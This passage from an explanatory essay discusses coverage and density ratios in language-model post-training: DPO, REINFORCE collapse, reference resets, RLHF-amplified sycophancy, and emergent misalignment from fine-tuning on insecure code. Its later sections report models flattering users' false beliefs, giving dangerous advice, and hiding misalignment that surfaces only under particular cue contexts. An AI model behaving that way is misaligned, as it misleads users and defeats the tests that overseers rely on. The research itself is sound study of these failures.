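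Pretraining can't be expected to supply coverage that the text lacks. If a tenth of the text's responses to a prompt are correct, the fraction of those correct responses that the model covers badly can be ten times the fraction of all the text's responses that it covers badly.

Developers usually judge pretraining by its cross-entropy loss, which equals KL(π_D ‖ π̂) plus a constant. KL is the average of the log ratio, whereas the coverage profile counts how often the ratio is large. The two are related by

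Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1),

but this bound is weak. With a KL divergence of 10 nats per response, it takes an N of about 10⁸⁷ to guarantee that Cov_N is at most 5%. KL also adds up over tokens, so longer responses make the bound worse.

KL divergence can exaggerate how much coverage a model lacks. Suppose a response makes up one in 1,000 of the training distribution. A dataset of 500 examples has a 61% chance of omitting it, and a model fitted to the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence would be infinite, even though the model fails to cover only 0.1% of the distribution. That gap still matters if a developer needs the missing response. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of candidate models contains the true distribution, coverage improves with more data without the dependence on response length that KL can have.

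In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than KL did, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one to build on. One proposed alternative is to choose a checkpoint by tournament. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other, counts the held-out responses that the other makes at least N times as likely, and selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. This method needs only held-out text, but it measures coverage of exact wordings, so it would underrate a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning.

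### What poor coverage costs

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the responses an algorithm must generate separately from those someone must score. They compare the learned policy with the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. C is the maximum density ratio between that best policy and the base model.

If rewards differ by at most 1 and there are enough features, an algorithm provably must generate a number of responses at least on the order of C or e^(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller, unless it has a constant fraction of all possible responses scored. With β = 0.05, the exponential is about 22,000. In the proof, a single hidden response has a high reward. The algorithm can draw from the base model until that response appears, or search through exponentially many policies for one that favours it.

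The number of scores can be much smaller than the number of generated responses. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a new way. The number of scores then depends on the number of features and not on C, while the number of generated responses still grows with C. Ordinary online DPO, which has every response scored, can also need about C scores. If reward differences are linear in the features, as these results assume, careful selection can save a lot of human effort, but improving a base model that almost never produces good responses still requires generating many responses.

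### Improving coverage round by round

In each round of *on-policy DPO*, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a person or an automated judge picks the better one, and training updates the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that each round can make the next round's data more informative.

They consider policies with linear features, so the distance r between the current policy and the target is a distance between two lists of weights. The coverage coefficient is at most e^(2r), and the squared distance after an update is proportional to that coefficient divided by the number of comparisons n. Leaving out constants,

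r_next ≈ e^r / √n.

Suppose r starts at 5, which allows a coefficient of 22,026, and each round has 10,000 comparisons. Then r falls to 1.48 after one round, 0.044 after two and 0.010 after three. The coefficient falls to 19 after the first round and 1.1 after the second, so the third-round comparisons are almost as informative as if the target policy had generated the responses. By the same formula, a learner that draws every response from the initial model would need about 200 million comparisons to reduce r to 0.010, instead of 30,000.

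The first batch has to be large enough to start this process. With 500 comparisons, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point. Kim and colleagues' general result has the same structure. To come within ε of the target, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about C log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R is the largest initial distance. With fresh samples, the number of comparisons needed still depends on C, but C is no longer multiplied by 1/ε².

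Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that does remove it. The sampler draws half the responses from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features as evenly as possible, and two rounds are then enough. Finding this distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, which would be difficult because a language model has a huge set of possible responses.

In a test on summarising posts, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stopped improving early and got worse after one pass. In a chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy training raised the length-adjusted win rate from 32.0% to 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%, so on-policy training was ahead only from the second round on. This is the expected pattern if the advantage comes from better data and not from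 a better loss function.

### How reward can rise while the best responses disappear

Other on-policy methods can make coverage much worse. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, two standard methods for training language models with rewards. The paper measures coverage by the expected number of attempts needed to get a best response, averaged over prompts.

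REINFORCE adjusts a score θ for each response, and the response's probability is proportional to e^θ. In the simplest case, each update changes the score in proportion to

π(y) × [r(y) − J(π)],

where J(π) is the current average reward. Common responses therefore change faster than rare ones. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and the remaining probability belongs to a vast number of different worthless answers. The average reward is 0.62. The decent answer's score rises by 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 per unit of training, and the best answer's by only 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.06.

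If training continues in small steps with exact gradients, the average reward climbs from 0.62 to 0.90, while the best answer's frequency falls from one response in 6 to about one in 420. At that point, the best answer's score rises about 270 times more slowly than at the start. The answer will eventually become common again, but someone watching the reward would see a long plateau and might reasonably stop training.

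Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse* and prove that it can be exponentially severe. For any permitted shortfall ε of at most 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and a base model that needs at most 6 attempts on average. Before REINFORCE settles within ε of the best reward, the expected number of attempts reaches

exp(Θ(1/√ε)),

where Θ hides a constant, and the number of training steps is at least of the order of this number divided by α√ε, where α is the learning rate. If the hidden constant were 1, the number of attempts would be about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and 485 million for ε = 0.0025. Drawing 17 responses from the base model and keeping the best would succeed at least 94% of the time.

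The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse. A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent it. For the policy to get within ε of the best reward, the penalty's coefficient β can be at most on the order of ε, and a penalty that weak has a strong effect only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

This is a constructed worst case, and it does not show how often trained language models collapse in the same way. Kim and colleagues' guarantee avoids the collapse because, under their assumptions, DPO's loss in each round is convex and the algorithm can find the exact minimum of that loss. Huang and colleagues argue that online DPO with a fixed reference is also prone to collapse because it has the same target policy as REINFORCE with a KL penalty, but their theorem covers only REINFORCE.

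### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the latest model after each round. If the algorithm solves every round exactly, then

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t exp(r/β), and so π_t ∝ π_base exp(t r/β).

The best responses never become less likely, and after t rounds the shortfall in reward is at most β log(C_base)/t, where C_base is the base model's expected number of attempts. If the rounds are approximate but accurate enough, the best responses stay at least half as likely as under the base model for most prompts. For a version of PPO with linear features, the number of training steps grows as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

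With β = 1 and C_base = 6, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes about 250 rounds, and the theorem requires each round to end within about 6 billionths of a nat of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

Resetting the reference model each round also weakens the protection from staying close to the original model. If each of ten rounds allows a density ratio of 2, the final model can make a response 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the original did. A harm with a probability of one in a million could then reach 0.1%, and after 20 rounds the limit would allow it any probability. A developer who checks only the divergence from the latest reference would see at most 0.69 nats in every round. In Huang and colleagues' proof for PPO, the ratio within a single round can be as large as e⁸, or 2,981, so two rounds could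 allow a factor of nearly 9 million.

By its formula, π_t is exactly the policy that a penalty of β/t to the original base model would give. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round with β = 0.1, if the algorithm solves both exactly. Resets make this policy easier to reach, but it is just as vulnerable to errors in the reward.

Suppose a reward model scores good answers 0.9 and a harmful answer 1, and the base model gives the harmful answer one time in a billion. With β = 1, each round of training multiplies the harmful answer's odds relative to the good ones by only 1.105. The harmful answer's probability is about 0.002% after 100 rounds, 33% after 200 and 99% after 250.

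Kim and colleagues object to resets for the related reason that repeated rounds concentrate the model on the single highest-scoring response. In their chat test, REBEL, a method with resets, reached a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The drop is small, but they had predicted it. Their alternative subtracts from the reward a multiple of log(π_t/π_base), which represents what earlier rounds have learned. With the full multiple, every round has the same target as training with a fixed reference, so the ratios do not compound. They used a much smaller multiple in the experiment, and the win rate rose in every round, to 44.1%.

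### New samples and new labels

In both of Kim and colleagues' experiments, fixed reward models scored the new responses. As in ordinary RLHF, people did not judge these responses, so the scores added no information about people's preferences beyond what was already in the old data.

In the earlier example of the polite and blunt answers, one unlucky comparison could lead the reward model to score answers that recommend a harmful drug higher. It would still give the wrong ranking even if it scored a million fresh responses. A hundred new human comparisons would almost certainly reveal the error, since people prefer the answer without the drug 73% of the time.

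When an algorithm learns from a reward model's scores, two parts of Kim and colleagues' error bound shrink with more samples and more rounds, but a third, the reward model's own error, does not. Fresh unlabelled responses still help to find policies that score well under the reward model and to measure how far the new model has moved, which is how Song and colleagues used them. They broaden the range of responses that appear in training but add no evidence about the true reward.

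New labels can come from people or, in mathematics and programming, from proof checkers and software tests. An automated test result is also new evidence, but only about what the test measures.

Even correct new labels do not help if the model never writes the important responses. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study methods that train a model against other versions of itself, using preferences that may be circular. They construct a problem in which a standard method needs exponentially many samples in 1/β. At β = 0.01, their bound implies a 90% chance that the policy is still far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples, but at β = 0.1 the bound is too weak to imply anything. Their own method removes the exponential dependence by searching for opponents that expose badly covered responses.

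This kind of exploration is less dangerous for text than for medical treatment because a reviewer can read a response before anyone acts on it. It still requires new judgements, so developers can't use it if they can't collect more preference data.

### What current training recipes do

Developers usually combine several training methods. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that use fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Example answers from people or stronger models can teach a model behaviour it would rarely produce alone. Training on the model's own responses mostly improves behaviour it can already produce, although strong guidance can sometimes extend that range.

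Huang and colleagues find little agreement among the training recipes for leading open models. DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically reset the reference and combine a KL penalty with clipping, which limits how much a change in probability can affect an update. Kimi K1.5 and K2 use a squared loss that has the effect of a reset without an explicit penalty. Other recipes keep the original reference throughout, and some drop the KL penalty.

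For a recipe with resets, the stated KL penalty therefore does not show how far the final model is from the original. A developer who keeps the original model can calculate the total density ratio of any response, but has to know which responses to check.

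## What can go wrong that response coverage does not prevent?

A developer who could calculate the density ratio of every response would still have to assume that the labels reward good responses on average and that users will send prompts like those in the dataset, because the ratios don't test either assumption.

### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

Random labelling mistakes average out as data accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can correct it or agree. Annotators pick the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With 25 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 1.2, so a pessimistic learner has no firm reason to favour agreement. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval is 0.37 to 0.45, and the learner assigns agreement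 the higher reward with near certainty because it has accurately estimated what annotators prefer.

Optimization then increases the bias. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and β = 0.1, training with a KL penalty raises that to 94%. Training with a mixed chi-squared penalty of the same strength still raises it to 58%. Coverage is excellent in both cases, since the density ratio of the agreeing answer is only 4.7 even at 94%.

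Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process in general. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the rate of agreement changes by

Cov(A, exp(r̂/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken under the reference policy and Z is the average of exp(r̂/β). Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average of exp(r̂/β). When optimization is weak, this reduces to comparing average rewards.

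The paper also shows that biased labels produce a higher average reward for agreement when the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one is positive, given unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley-Terry model. A majority preference for agreement is not enough to meet this condition. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine tenths of the corrections but only 1% of the time against the rest, the average log-odds is slightly negative, and weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

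Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimization was harmful only where the reward was wrong.

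This kind of failure has reached users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. The paper also summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched users' beliefs.

Newer measurements complicate the idea that annotators simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three human preference datasets and recorded whether agreement was appropriate. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

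| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the example above. But much of this preference concerns claims that deserve agreement. A reward model could still learn from such data to favor agreement in general, even with false claims.

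The figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena may be large because its voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who share a misconception will favour answers that confirm it. However, the datasets differ in their prompts and instructions as well as their labellers, so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them.

Replacing people with an automated judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against grading rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than with rules that suppressed those values. They had chosen values likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

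Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 20%. To apply this penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, and the preference labels don't provide either.

### When wrong rewards still produce good behaviour

Pessimism can sometimes compensate for wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies for simulated robots after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. The table shows some of their results for ATAC, an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues based on relative pessimism. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

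| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, one mediocre policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 |
| Hopping robot, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker, one mediocre policy | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 73 |
| Running robot, mediocre and expert policies | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 41 |

On the first dataset, a policy trained to maximise the opposite of the true reward did better than one trained on the true reward. In the recorded episodes, the robot fell after 457 steps on average. With the policy trained on the opposite reward, it stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps.

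This happens because the recordings stop when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final step when training on wrong rewards. An action that causes a fall therefore leads outside the data, where a pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values. Suppose the negated reward is −1 for every step of hopping. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100, but the algorithm can value leaving the data as low as −200, so the robot keeps hopping.

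Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the recorded reward without leaving the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*. It produces good behaviour if the dataset has a *positive bias*, meaning that every near-solution of the constrained problem also has a high true return, whichever of the wrong rewards the algorithm uses. Data from an optimal policy have this property because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data from a poor policy can also have it if failures cut recordings short.

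A fall never ends the running robot's episodes early, so good and bad episodes all last 1,000 steps. Staying within the data therefore doesn't show whether the robot runs well, and wrong rewards led to worse results than imitation. The second row shows a related problem with records from many policies. They contain more ways to stay upright, including bad ones, and the reward has to distinguish between them. Broader coverage therefore helps when the reward is right but can make a wrong reward more harmful.

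The result also depends on the algorithm. On the walker's data, CQL scored 81 with the true reward and 2 with all rewards set to zero. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward. A developer who had only the wrong reward could not do this, and so should not expect to match the scores in the table.

A more practical version of the idea is to remove dangerous situations from the data. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. One of these algorithms, ATAC, met the safety limit in about half of the tasks, which is comparable to specialised methods that used all the data and were given the limit.

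Hospital records do not automatically have the right bias, because both death and discharge end a stay, so a short record may describe a failure or a success. Preference data with flattering answers also lack this bias. The dataset contains both agreeing and correcting answers, so a policy can flatter every user while giving only answers that the dataset covers.

### Prompts outside the dataset

For a language model, coverage involves prompts as well as responses. If ρ is the distribution of prompts, the full density ratio is

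[ρ_use(x) / ρ_data(x)] × [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The guarantees for preference training usually assume that each prompt is as common in the dataset as in actual use. If medical questions make up 0.1% of the dataset and 20% of actual use, they are 200 times as common in use. Even if the trained model is no more than 5 times as likely to give any response to these questions as the dataset is to contain it, a question and response together can be 1,000 times as common in use as in the dataset.

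Learning one task can change a model's behaviour on prompts that never appear in the dataset. This happens because fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt.

Suppose a simple model describes each prompt with two numbers. The first is 1 for coding requests and 0 for general questions, and the second is 1 for all prompts. The log-odds of harmful behaviour are a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, and the probability of harmful behaviour is initially 0.1% for all prompts. If fine-tuning on harmful code raises the log-odds for coding requests by 8, the probability for those requests rises to 75%. Gradient descent divides the change equally between the two weights, so the log-odds for general questions rise by 4, and the probability of harmful behaviour on them rises from 0.1% to 5.2%.

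Putting the whole change on the first weight would fit the training data equally well and leave general questions unaffected. It would also have the same KL divergence on coding requests, so measuring it there can't distinguish the two solutions. But it requires a larger total change in the weights, 8 compared with 5.7.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this kind of spillover can be severe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. On unrelated questions, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which they called *emergent misalignment*. The training was plain imitation, so a model could match its data perfectly on coding requests, with a coverage coefficient of 1, and still misbehave on other requests.

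*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the study. One model learned to give secure code in response to the same requests. Another learned to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code caused the misalignment.

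Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two became clearly more misaligned in both runs than models trained on secure code. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each.

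Other harmful data can still misalign small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful advice and measured misalignment rates of 39% for medical advice, 51% for finance and 42% for extreme sports. The format of the data may explain part of the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted datasets between advice and code without changing their content, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic instructions and responses based on the same texts did.

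### Remedies and their costs

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first four result columns show the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after training on each kind of harmful data. To show whether a remedy blocks harmless learning, the last column gives the percentage of correct answers on three arithmetic tasks in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings.

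| Remedy | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 30–38 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0–1 |
| 5% general data, random | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 29–38 |
| 5% general data, selected | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 33–38 |

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty only on the fine-tuning prompts, but it also reduced misalignment on unrelated prompts, probably because it restricted learning as a whole. In the two-number model, halving the change on coding requests also halves the change on general questions, which lowers harmful behaviour on those questions from 5.2% to 0.7%. The same restriction kept the real model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. But the penalty did not block all new learning. The model answered no questions about Faroese texts correctly before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it answered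 45% correctly with the penalty and 42% without it. On school mathematics, a smaller model reached 88% with the penalty and 91% without it.

Mixing in general data directly constrains the model on unrelated prompts. In the two-number model, this holds the second weight in place, so fine-tuning has to change the first. A KL penalty measured on general prompts should work similarly. For the selected data, Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Mixing in the selected data also led to fewer incoherent answers than mixing in random data. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so small differences between the remedies may be noise.

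Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmless examples with harmful ones in the training data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when an instruction asked for the answer in a coding template. They also trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with 20% poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

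The two-number model behaves the same way. A general question in a coding template might have a first number of ½. If mixing has moved the whole change of 8 to the first weight, the log-odds for this question still rise by 4, while those for ordinary questions do not rise.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data passed the standard tests but gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no effect. Further training on good data helped more than mixing it in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the coding template fell to 0.41%, still ten times the rate without the template.

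Stopping early is a simpler remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version without a statistically significant rise in misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, this version had learned 75–100% of the coding task, and 93% on average. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can be true if a model can learn most of the task, but not the last few percent, before misalignment appears. Early stopping also requires a test that detects misalignment, and Schreiber and Goldstein's test did not include the kinds of prompts that revealed hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

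### What a better coefficient could detect

A change in the mix of prompts is the easiest of these failures to detect. A developer with a sample of real prompts can compare it with the dataset. A coefficient based on the model's own features could match a reworded question to a familiar one, and would flag questions about subjects that the dataset hardly contains.

Such a coefficient would be harder to interpret for emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far 822 prompts were from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single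 prompts would be less accurate. The measurement uses only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer could still use it to choose which prompts to test.

Judged by a coverage coefficient, prompts close to the data would be safe, but in this result they were the most dangerous because the data were harmful. Distance from the data can show where fine-tuning will have the most effect, but someone has to judge the training examples to know whether that effect is good.

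Tests then have to include prompts that resemble the training data. Even with the right template, a tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer at a rate of 0.41%. The same number of answers to ordinary questions would probably include no misaligned ones.

No coefficient computed from prompts and responses can detect systematic label error, because datasets with correct and incorrect labels can have identical coverage. For flattery, a developer needs labels from people who have checked the facts, or who are not judging answers to their own questions. For control tasks, Li, Misra and colleagues suggest training on deliberately wrong rewards and measuring the true return of the resulting policies. If the policies do well, the limits of the data explain much of their performance and the reward matters less. This test needs a simulator or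 real trials, which a fixed dataset does not provide.
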